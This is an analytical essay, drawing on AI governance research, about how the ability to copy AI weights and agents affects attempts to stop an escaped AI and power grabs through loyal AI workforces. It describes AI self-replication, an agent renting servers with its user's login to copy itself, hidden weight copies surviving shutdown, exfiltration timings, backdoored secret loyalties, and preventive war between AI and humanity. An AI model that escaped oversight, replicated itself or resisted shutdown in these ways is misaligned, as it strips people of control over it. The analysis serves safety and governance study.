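# How the ability to copy AI systems affects conflict and control

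## What is copied when an AI is copied

A trained AI model is a computer file. Whoever holds the file can duplicate it, keep the duplicates in several countries, and run the model on as many suitable computers as they can find or pay for. Starting another copy takes a few hours and an available machine, whereas people can't be copied, and raising and training another experienced engineer takes decades. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study how this difference affects two kinds of conflict. In one, people are trying to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. In the other, some people command a great many copies of an AI while their rivals command few or none.

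A "copy" of an AI can mean a file on a disk, a model running on a server, or one of the hundreds of working sessions that a server may be handling at once. These cost very different amounts, and destroying one can leave the others untouched.

### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. A model's weights are the numbers that set those strengths. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network over a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Once training ends, the weights and the layout of the network together determine how the model responds to any input, so two machines with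 the same weights and layout have the same model.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone, called pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pre-trained its Kimi K2 model, which has a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Making a second Kimi K2 requires none of this work, only copying the file that holds the weights. Developers who refine a finished model also start from its existing weights.

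Inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, uses processor time and electricity for every answer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-122B, needs two high-end processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Running it around the clock for a year would therefore cost about $44,000 to $70,000. A thief who steals the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training it but still needs the money or hardware to run it.

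A model alone only turns an input into an output. To do anything over many steps, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry on towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding". An AI agent is a model plus a harness.

### The file on the disk

A stored copy is a duplicate of the weights file. Its size is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion weights at about one byte each, and its file is about 119 gigabytes (GB). A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight takes one terabyte (TB). Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion weights but stores most of them in half a byte each. The chipmaker AMD (2026) measured its file at 1.56 TB. Any of these files fits on an ordinary hard drive.

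How long does it take to send one somewhere else? Network speeds come in bits and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to the byte. A 119 GB file is therefore 952 gigabits, and a line carrying one gigabit per second moves it in 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes. The same sum gives these times for other sizes and speeds:

| File | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
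|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (119 GB) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| A trillion weights at one byte each (1 TB) | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

These are best cases because they assume that the transfer has the line to itself and runs at full speed. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at a tenth of that speed, defenders have ten times as long to notice the transfer.

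A stored copy of an AI system needs only disk space. It uses no processor time, and on an unplugged drive it uses no power, so it is easy to hide and hard to detect. Deleting a stored copy matters only if it is the last one, and perhaps not even then, because a server that has already loaded the weights can keep running and its operator can write them back to disk. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, there is no realistic way to track down every copy, and Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot recall these models.

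### The model on the server

To run a model, an operator has to load all of its weights into the fast memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. This applies even to Kimi K3, which consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for any one token. Different tokens use different experts, so the complete set must stay in memory, as AMD explains.

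Running the model therefore takes much more hardware than storing it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for serving models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, and on the slightly older B200 it needs at least sixteen. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more processors, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Even for the smaller Kimi K2, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives 16 GPUs as the smallest practical cluster on one common type of chip. Somebody with a stolen copy of such a model can't run it without access to hardware of this class.

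Shutting down the server stops every session on it at once but leaves the stored copies of the model intact. An operator with another suitable machine can load a copy there and resume. Stopping a model permanently requires removing every copy or keeping everyone who has one away from suitable hardware.

### One loaded model, many instances

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). Inference reads the model's weights without changing them, so a server can load one copy of the weights and run many instances from it at the same time.

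Each session does need some memory of its own. In AMD's set-up for Kimi K3, the weights fill about 205 GB on each of eight GPUs. One session at the model's maximum length of about a million tokens adds about 15 GB per GPU, and most sessions are far shorter. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind a rival serving program, gives a fixed amount of about 54 megabytes per session plus about 27 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a session of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a third of a gigabyte on each GPU, about one six-hundredth of what the weights take. Sessions that open with the same text, such as identical instructions, can share the memory for that part.

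AMD's sample configuration allows 64 sessions at once, and LMSYS ran tests with 256. Operators have good reason to fill a server, because the weights take up the same amount of memory for one session as for hundreds. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) lists spreading this memory use across sessions among the main benefits of serving at scale. The limit comes from processor time, which the sessions share, so past a certain point each new one slows the rest. The number of instances anyone can run therefore depends on the supply of GPUs and hardly at all on the number of weight files.

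Ending an instance achieves very little. The server frees that session's memory for the next request, while the weights stay loaded and other sessions continue. Only the unsaved part of the instance's context is lost.

### What does not travel with the weights

That last loss can matter because a model doesn't write its experiences into its weights as it works. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives an example. A user asks the model for three random numbers. In its private reasoning, the model lists five, then gives the user the first three. The user next asks for the other two. The model can answer only if the user's software sends the earlier reasoning back with the new question, which the card instructs developers to do at every turn. Copying the weights of Kimi K3 to another machine would not copy the two leftover numbers.

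The same holds for everything else an agent picks up outside training. Its notes sit in ordinary files, its passwords and accounts belong to various services, and a person or organization owns the processors it runs on. A copy made from the weights alone has all the abilities and habits of the original, but no information about what the original was doing. For this reason, Air and colleagues counted the harness and instructions as parts of the copy, along with the weights, when they tested whether AI agents could set up working copies of themselves on other machines.

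Notes and instructions are small and easy to send. Passwords are just as easy to copy, but unlike weights, they can be cancelled. The service that issued a password can make it stop working for every copy of the AI at once, and a bank can similarly freeze an account. Hardware can't be copied, so each additional server has to be obtained separately.

### Partial copies

People can copy an AI without taking its weights. The best-known method is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student learns to imitate the teacher and gains some of its abilities in a new set of weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to improve another of its models,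 V3, reportedly for about $10,000.

The price is a little misleading because it leaves out the pre-training of V3, and a student model without expensive pre-training cannot learn much from 1,000 examples. Distillation also needs a teacher model to imitate, so it spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones. But a company that guards its weights perfectly can still let others copy much of what its model can do by selling access to it. Shutting down the teacher afterwards has no effect on the student.

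The other kind of partial copy includes everything except the weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay by eggsyntax, describes how this could work with OpenClaw, a free harness that became hugely popular early that year. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, set out an OpenClaw agent's character and aims and distinguish it from other agents. The agent runs on whatever commercial model it calls over the internet. In the essay's example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her login at a hosting company to rent a small server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its own files and starts the second agent. Even with a generous allowance for notes and history, the upload takes about a second on a slow home connection, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

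An agent that runs on a closed commercial model uses it by sending requests to a data centre. It can copy its own files but not the model's weights, unless it breaks into the company. The copy needs a host for its server, a company willing to answer its requests, and money to pay both, and either the host or the company can cut it off. It can switch to a different model, including an open-weight one running on hardware that no AI company oversees, but its competence then changes, because the copied files contain its character and aims but not its abilities. The essay rates the danger well below that of a model escaping with its own weights and compares it to computer viruses, but expects it to arrive sooner because it requires so little of the agent.

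### Hinton's contrast with brains

The best-known explanation of why AI systems can be copied comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) explains that engineers build digital computers so that different machines run the same program in exactly the same way. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it makes the software separable from the hardware. A brain runs on very little power by exploiting the peculiarities of its own cells, but as a result, what it has learned is of no use to any other brain. Hinton calls the brain's kind of computation "mortal", because the knowledge dies with the hardware, and the digital kind "immortal". In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he specified that a digital mind can survive the destruction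 of all its computers as long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere.

People can pass on knowledge only by imitation, with one person trying to reproduce what another says and does, a process Hinton describes as "slow and painful". Digital models can imitate each other too, through distillation, but they can also be copied exactly. Thousands of copies can also train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy ends up with what all of them learned.

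"Immortal" describes only the weights, and only while somebody has both the file and a machine able to run it. Individual sessions still end. The averaging happens while copies are in training. Instances at work for customers do not change their weights, so when one of them finds a useful technique, it reaches the others only through notes they can read or the training of a later model.

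## Arguments that copying gives an AI, or its owner, power

Arguments about how copying affects power long predate language models. Most of them concerned brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce one person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. The economist Robin Hanson set out the economics of such programs in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and later in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but much of the reasoning applies to any capable worker that exists as a file. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, applied such reasoning to intelligent software of any kind in a January 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. His paper of the same year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, focuses on emulations.

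Emulations and trained AIs may differ most in their motives. An emulation would start with a human's concern for itself, whereas a trained AI's motives come from its training and may not include such concern. Several of these arguments depend on whether an AI has this concern.

### Skill bought once and used many times

Hanson's example in 1994 was an emulated contract lawyer. A copy of her needs no childhood or law school and can start work as soon as it has a computer to run on. If she is content for copies to exist as long as they can earn a tolerable living, a lender can pay for a copy's hardware and collect the debt from its wages. Lenders have reason to keep doing this until pay in contract law falls to the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept. Hanson expects that by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers will be copies of one person. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial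 Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) compares the cost of raising a child in the United States, $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, with the cost of duplicating a digital mind, which is the price of access to hardware.

Copying also changes how much training is worth buying. A $10 million course is not worth buying for a single lawyer, but spread across a million copies of an AI it costs $10 each. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies this point to AI companies, which may spend enormous sums training one system because every copy benefits. The paper notes that Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. It estimates that a person taking in ten tokens a second for 30 years would receive about 10 billion, or 1,800 times fewer than Qwen2.5.

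Copying also lets an owner experiment with training. Shulman imagines training thousands or millions of copies of one emulation with different teaching methods, using the best performers as the template for the next round and deleting the rest. Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a great deal and workers hardly at all, since a failed trainee wastes only one course of training, while a brilliant one can be copied to fill every vacancy. Dwarkesh Patel applies the same idea to companies staffed by AI in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he gives it only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

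Hanson and Sotala also saw limits to the power that copying gives. Hanson thought that a large family of copies would suffer in any trade that depends on creativity, because it would lack diverse ideas. Hardware is another limit. Sotala tried to estimate how many copies an AI could run on the largest reported botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which had 350,000 machines. The estimate was 12,000 copies, assuming that personal computers became a hundred times faster than in 2012 and that a mind needed 10 trillion operations per second. Sotala also cites a study in which effective botnets rarely exceeded a few thousand machines, and 3,000 machines would support only about a hundred copies. Both estimates account for processing speed but not for the fast memory that a model like Kimi K3 needs.

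### Survival through spare copies

A workforce of copies is also hard to destroy. Hanson's uploads keep backups, so if an accident destroys one, its owner can install the latest backup in a new body. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) extends this to whole institutions. It considers how long a government run by AI systems could last, and points out that such systems would not age and that, with copies in many places, an assassin or an accident could not remove them. If an earthquake destroyed one data centre, the institution could restore what it lost from another. The information would be lost completely only if every site were destroyed at about the same time.

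Suppose someone has hidden 20 copies of a model's weights, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance that they destroy all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one copy survives is about 88%.

That result depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a single method finds every copy at once. Something can survive only in the other 70% of cases, so the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.878, or about 61%. The same sum for other numbers of copies gives:

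| Stored copies | Chance that at least one survives, if each is found separately | The same, with a 30% chance that one method finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 70% |

The last column never passes 70%, however many copies there are, so a shared weakness is much more useful to the defenders than better searching. If they raise their success rate against single copies from 90% to 95%, the chance that at least one of 20 copies survives falls to 64%. With 100 copies, the same improvement leaves that chance above 99%, and only a method that reaches all of them will help.

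The probabilities are invented, and in a real case the second would be the harder one to estimate. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but warn that it fails for larger interference, such as a meteor strike that affects every bit in a computer. They conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy a well-spread institution. An escaped AI would face intelligent opponents, who would look for whatever its copies have in common, such as a single hosting company or a flaw in widely used software that they all depend on. If the AI keeps a list of its copies so that they can find one another, that list is another shared weakness.

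Defenders who control the hardware suitable for running an AI may not need to find every copy of it, so the survival of a copy matters less than it may seem.

### Readiness to lose single copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations might come to accept jobs with a high risk of death that most people would refuse at any pay. An emulation could earn a lot by making a copy to try something risky, although the copy would most likely run out of money and lose its computer. Some emulations would see that as death, while others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. Those less troubled by the loss would take more of the profitable gambles, buy more copies with the proceeds and eventually outnumber the rest.

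Shulman builds his central concept, the superorganism, on this attitude. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman suggests that members might accept this because they believe a person survives as long as somebody with the same memories and character carries on. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards saying that a person survives the destruction of their body if an exact copy appears elsewhere. Members might also hold the ordinary view of death but care about something more than their own survival. For example, a soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her will look after her family and her plans.

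Shulman then applies the idea to a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-interested individuals have a strong reason not to strike, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism, however, can replace its dead from stored copies as soon as it has computers to run them. Shulman argues that the loss would be no worse for its members than the deletions that happen on an ordinary working day.

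This works only if the computers are easy to replace. Shulman has the victor build new ones from the spoils of war, but it is unclear how much anyone could seize after a strike that destroys the other side completely. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes an attack with better spoils, in which the attacker breaks into a rival's computers and replaces the digital workers there. The machines keep running, and the rival's production passes to the attacker. Where the hardware itself is at risk, Hanson's later view seems more accurate. He argues that emulations need not fear death but would fear the destruction that war brings. In 1994, Hanson had seen no clear military consequences. He treated soldiers with backups as cheaper labour, and if both sides have cheap soldiers, we can infer little about whether attack costs less than defence.

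Criminal law also relies on individuals' fear of punishment. Bostrom and Shulman expect that threats of personal punishment would not deter members of a self-sacrificing group, and that courts might instead have to threaten the group's goals or whoever created it. A group with members in several countries could also withstand action by any one government.

### Shared goals and cheap coordination

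A large group of workers has power only if its members act together. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people find this hard even when they all want the same thing. If each dollar paid into a common project produces $5 of benefit, spread evenly over 1,000 members, a member who pays in a dollar gets back half a cent. Each member therefore does better by letting the others pay, and the project fails even though everyone would have gained from it. People get round the problem with taxes, contracts, supervisors and police, all of which cost money.

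By contrast, Sotala argues, copied digital minds that lacked self-interest and shared one set of goals would contribute the dollar without enforcement, because they would care about the $5 and not about who receives it. They might also understand one another better, since many human misunderstandings arise when two people attach different meanings to the same word.

But copies of a mind can have conflicting goals. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it refers to whoever holds it, as "I should be rich" does. Two copies with that goal are rivals for the same money. If the goal is "nobody should die of malaria", both copies want the same outcome and either can give way to the other. Bostrom and Shulman therefore claim only that an owner can get a population of identically motivated agents by copying an AI with non-indexical goals. Human goals are partly indexical, and Finnveden and colleagues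 warn that copies of one human brain could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

Sotala makes the same reservation in economic terms. If copies compete for work, their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of their hardware, leaving each copy poor. Together they may earn a large share of the world's income, but this income gives them power only if they can pool it. Sotala thinks copying could even be a disadvantage for emulations that cooperate no better than people do.

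An instance of a present-day AI system takes much of its purpose from its instructions, so instances with identical weights can have opposed tasks. For example, a buyer and a seller could each use the same model to bargain for them. Whether the two instances would still favour each other has to be tested by experiment.

### Testing a copy, then resetting it

Even a group of copies that starts with the same values may not keep them, since the copies have different experiences and experience changes people. In Shulman's solution, somebody saves an emulation at a given moment and makes copies from the saved file for testing. Testers give those copies psychological examinations and staged temptations, and inspect the software directly while it runs. If the results are good, the owner makes as many working copies from the same file as there are jobs to fill. Each copy works for a short time, and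 the owner deletes it before its values have had time to drift and starts a fresh one.

People do their best work when rested and interested, so an employer could save a brain emulation at its peak and use copies of that version for every short task. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work in an emulation economy. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but anything a spur learned on the job would be lost when it ended.

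Shulman is more interested in political uses. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of a few tested AI systems, enough for one copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use them to keep dangerous weapons out of private hands or protect a liberal constitution, but it could also use them to make a tyranny permanent. Two governments that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The inspectors could look at everything without taking secrets home, because they could send only short public messages and would then be reset to an earlier state.

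Bostrom and Shulman later called AI enforcers of this kind "treaty bots". They warned that if both sides build the bot together, the more skilled side may be able to hide a flaw that the other cannot find. They suggested that the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this arrangement fails if the less skilled side cannot build a bot good enough for the job.

Existing AI models have part of Shulman's procedure built in, because every new session with a language model starts from the same tested weights by default. An emulation would have to accept its own deletion, or somebody would have to force it. Drift can still enter a language model's behavior through the notes an agent leaves for later sessions and through further training.

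The testing step is less secure, because a clever copy may suspect that it is being tested, and its behavior then may not show how it would act otherwise. Hanson counts this suspicion as an advantage, because emulations that can never rule out being in a simulation will behave loyally whenever something unusual happens. That advantage disappears if they can tell a simulation from a real situation.

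### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms so strongly that one of them, or an alliance of several, might eventually govern the world. Hanson replied in 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that members who share values can coordinate better, but disputed how much better and what drawbacks come with it.

Agents that share goals can still fail to coordinate. Two commanders who both want to win can send all their troops to the same bridge because neither knows what the other has ordered. Hanson writes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and looks to biology and business for evidence of how worthwhile it is to share values. The parts of one brain are well aligned, members of a species are much less so, and a team is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy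 to achieve and decisive, he would expect to see more of them at large scales.

Hanson also doubts that they would be cheap. He reads Shulman as treating values as a small file that every part of a large mind can consult. In a real mind, values may be tangled up with everything else, and parts may change their values as they adapt to different jobs. Finding and correcting these changes could be very expensive. Constant resetting avoids that expense but loses the adaptation. A single version that is good on average at a hundred jobs may be worse at each of them than a specialist, and there may be no way to merge a hundred specialists back into one mind.

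Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to loyalty. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its own running. Emulations would already need property rights to protect themselves from other families of copies, and extending the same rules to members of one family would take little extra effort. He concludes that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect them to span the world.

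The reply's point about merging is weaker for trained AI models, because copies of a neural network can pool what they learn in training, as Hinton explained. Its point about tangled values holds up better. A model's values are spread through its weights rather than written in a separate file, so copying the weights also copies the values. But retraining the copies for different jobs may alter those values in ways that nobody intended.

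The argument about contracts seems to me the weakest for the conflicts at issue here, because contracts need courts to enforce them. A company with a million AI workers can rely on courts, but an AI that has escaped its owners can't, and neither can a small group planning to overthrow a government. Shulman specifically mentions this advantage of superorganisms, which could coordinate where formal legal methods are unavailable.

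Even without retraining, copies may come into conflict with each other. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would be very loyal while others "might fight constantly". He observed that identical twins raised together turn out more different than those raised apart, and guessed that someone with a million duplicates would try even harder to be unlike them. In *The Age of Em*, members of a clan (all the copies of one original human) trust each other more than identical twins do now, but the clan has to maintain that trust by keeping its members from arguing or competing. Clan members who trust each other may also favour one another across firms and offices, at everyone else's expense.

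Copies also share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an enemy with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it until some form of manipulation worked, then use it on all the other copies. The large body of data that makes copies predictable to their owner also makes them predictable to anyone else who gets the file.

### Copies in the service of a few people

A person who owns a skilled, replaceable and obedient AI workforce benefits from all of these mechanisms, even if the AI does not act for itself. Davidson and colleagues argue that this could make it much easier to seize control of a country.

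Even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to administer their decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. Troops often decline to take part in coups, and an employee who learns of an illegal plan may tell the press. A leader who replaced these people with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need their consent. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect, and the leader could replace even the human allies who had helped carry it out.

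Copying matters most in the scenario where AI systems are secretly loyal to one person. Human conspirators have to recruit people one at a time, and anyone they approach might inform on them. The head of an AI company would only need to hide a loyalty in one model, because an entire AI workforce could be copies of that model. The loyalty could also pass to later models if the compromised systems designed them.

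The ability to test copies of an AI helps both coup plotters and the overseers trying to stop them. A plotter today has to guess which officers will join in. Davidson and colleagues observe that a plotter who could reliably work out which AI systems would go along with a coup would run much less risk. Overseers can run the same tests on their own copies, as often as they like, without alerting the deployed systems. What they learn about one copy applies to every copy in the same set-up, so a single discovery could expose the whole conspiracy. Which side benefits more depends largely on who has access to the weights and training data, and who has the better AI for examining them. A company whose AI is far ahead of its auditors' might build in a secret loyalty that the auditors cannot detect.

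All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The scenarios of open or secret loyalty also assume that governments and armies have handed important work to it. While people still do that work, they can hinder a coup by refusing to take part. But a plotter might not need to control everything, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

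The proposed safeguards try to prevent one loyalty from spreading through a whole institution. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Bostrom and Shulman would put autonomous security forces under the joint control of several parts of society. But buying from several suppliers protects a government only if their systems are independent. Davidson and colleagues note that the systems in a workforce could have different training and instructions yet all descend from one secretly loyal model, and that its maker could design the loyalty to survive later training.

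## What bargaining and deterrence theory say about a copyable opponent

Power gained by copying need not lead to war. Whichever side expects to lose, the people or the AI, might concede instead of fighting. Most conflicts end this way. Political scientists have a standard model of why some lead to war instead, and it can be used to work out whether copying makes a fight more likely.

### Why two rational sides would fight

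Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything, but fighting would cost the AI c_A and humanity c_H. The AI's expected payoff from a war is p − c_A, and humanity's is 1 − p − c_H. These add up to less than 1, so any deal that gives the AI more than p − c_A and less than p + c_H is better for both sides than fighting.

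For example, suppose the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.2 to the AI and 0.6 to humanity, so both prefer to war any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4.

James Fearon used this model in a 1995 article to ask what could stop rational states from reaching such a deal. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists Fearon's three answers. The sides may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. Clifton sets the last aside, following the political scientist Robert Powell, because two countries that agree on their chances of winning could award a disputed territory by a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting.

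In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around our decisions, and have roughly human-level power. The last condition matters because much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us. Goldstein mentions in passing that the opponent might be "a swarm of identical, less powerful agents acting in concert", but does not examine what copying changes. The applications to copying below therefore extend the argument, and Goldstein might not accept all of them.

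### Copies are hard to count

Goldstein's first cause of war is disagreement about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.5 and people put it at 0.2. If fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, the AI will accept no less than a 0.4 share and people no less than 0.7. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. No deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than the combined damage.

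Goldstein gives many reasons why AI makes such disagreement likely. Nobody has fought a war of this kind, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the odds of winning one. AI systems may also analyse evidence differently from people. Some people may assume that AI will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. But Goldstein concedes that a war can be hard to predict in the same way for both sides, who might then still agree on the odds.

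Copying makes it less likely that both sides are equally unsure, because the AI may know how many hidden copies it has while its opponents do not. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that inspectors could see and count nuclear systems, which made treaties possible, whereas a developer can copy code, conceal it or disclose only part of it.

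Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the AI has few hidden copies and would win a war with probability 0.2, and a 20% chance that it has many and would win with probability 0.6. The costs of war are again 0.1 for each side. People could offer the AI 0.5, which even the stronger AI would accept, and keep 0.5 for certain. Or they could offer 0.1, which only the weaker AI would accept. They would then have an 80% chance of keeping 0.9 and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.3 to them, for an average of 0.78. The lower offer has the higher average, so people rationally accept a 20% risk of war. They would offer 0.5 only if they thought the chance that the AI was strong was more than two-thirds.

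An AI can't convince its opponents that it has many copies just by saying so, since an AI with few would make the same claim. It could prove the claim by revealing where the copies are, but then its opponents would know where to strike.

This problem mainly concerns stored copies. Running instances need hardware, so outsiders can estimate an upper limit on their number. They know much less about what would survive an attack.

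### Attacking before the numbers grow

War can also break out when both sides know the odds exactly, if the odds are about to change. Goldstein describes two rounds of bargaining in which the AI is stronger in the second. People foresee that whatever they agree to now, the AI will be able to demand more later, so they may prefer to attack while they are ahead. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. The AI can foresee the attack and may strike first.

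Suppose resources worth 1 are at stake in each of two rounds. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in the second. The winner of a first-round war keeps the resources from both rounds. Attacking in the first round therefore gives people a 0.7 chance of getting 2, for an expected value of 1.4 minus the cost of the war.

If people keep the peace, they can get at most everything at stake in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round, they would win a war with probability 0.3, so an AI with the upper hand in negotiations need only offer them 0.3 minus the cost of fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 minus that cost to people, which is less than they can expect from attacking.

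If fighting does 0.1 of damage to people, attacking is worth 1.3 to them and peace is worth 1.2. The AI could promise people 0.4 in the second round, which would give them 1.4 in total and leave the AI with 0.6. If people attacked, the AI could expect only 0.6 minus the damage to itself, so both sides would do better if the AI kept this promise. But people know in advance that the AI can demand 0.8 once the second round arrives.

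The result depends on some strong assumptions. Both sides know the odds, the two rounds matter equally, a war now costs people as much as a war later, and a defeated side never recovers. It also depends on who has the upper hand in the later negotiations. If people do, they can push the AI down to what it would get from fighting. With costs of 0.1 on each side, the values to people are:

| AI's chance in the second round | Attack now | Peace, if the AI has the upper hand later | Peace, if people have the upper hand later |
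|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

People have no reason to attack if the AI's chance of winning rises no higher than 0.6, but if it rises to 0.9, they do better to attack now, no matter who has the advantage later. Peace therefore requires a limit on the AI's growth or a promise that people can believe.

Goldstein expects AI to grow stronger through larger training runs, sudden new abilities, and AI systems that improve AI. Copying adds a faster route, because training a better model takes weeks or months, while an AI that gains access to a data centre could be running many more instances there within hours. A rapid shift in power leaves the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation, as the political scientist Jack Levy argued in work that Goldstein quotes.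 Goldstein also cites a 1996 paper by Fearon, which found that rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift.

Copying also makes computers hard to bargain over. Goldstein compares disputes about an AI's off-switch to disputes over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a decisive advantage to whichever neighbour held it. A deal that lets an AI keep a data centre similarly strengthens the AI's bargaining position, since it can use the data centre to run more copies and then reopen the deal.

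However, hidden copies can make an attack less attractive. Suppose that after a human victory, a stored copy might find enough hardware to bring the AI back at full second-round strength. If that happened, people would get 0.2 in that round instead of 1. With the numbers above, attacking is worse than peace once the chance of this passes about 18%. An AI that has already spread widely may therefore be safer from attack than one that is about to spread. Both sides know that people's best time to strike is before the copies disperse.

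These incentives also apply between governments. Fearon (2026) describes a common path to war between major powers. States arm to strengthen their bargaining position on issues other than their own security, and the perceived change in relative power raises the risk of preventive war. A government that buys processors to run more copies of an AI system is arming in this sense, even if it has no plan to attack anyone.

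### Would an AI copy itself or improve itself?

Whether an AI grows by copying itself or by improving itself matters because copying needs more hardware, which outsiders can watch and limit, while a better model may get more out of the hardware it already has. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that an AI might avoid improving itself because the improved version might have different goals and the ability to pursue them at the original's expense. Until an AI can reliably pass its goals on to a successor, it has the same reason to fear a smarter AI as people do.

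Salib, a law professor, does not conclude that an AI would avoid this danger by copying itself, even though an exact copy involves no new training and has the same goals. Copies are rivals if their goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to the system that holds it, as when each copy wants to be the one that bends the most metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments sometimes do.

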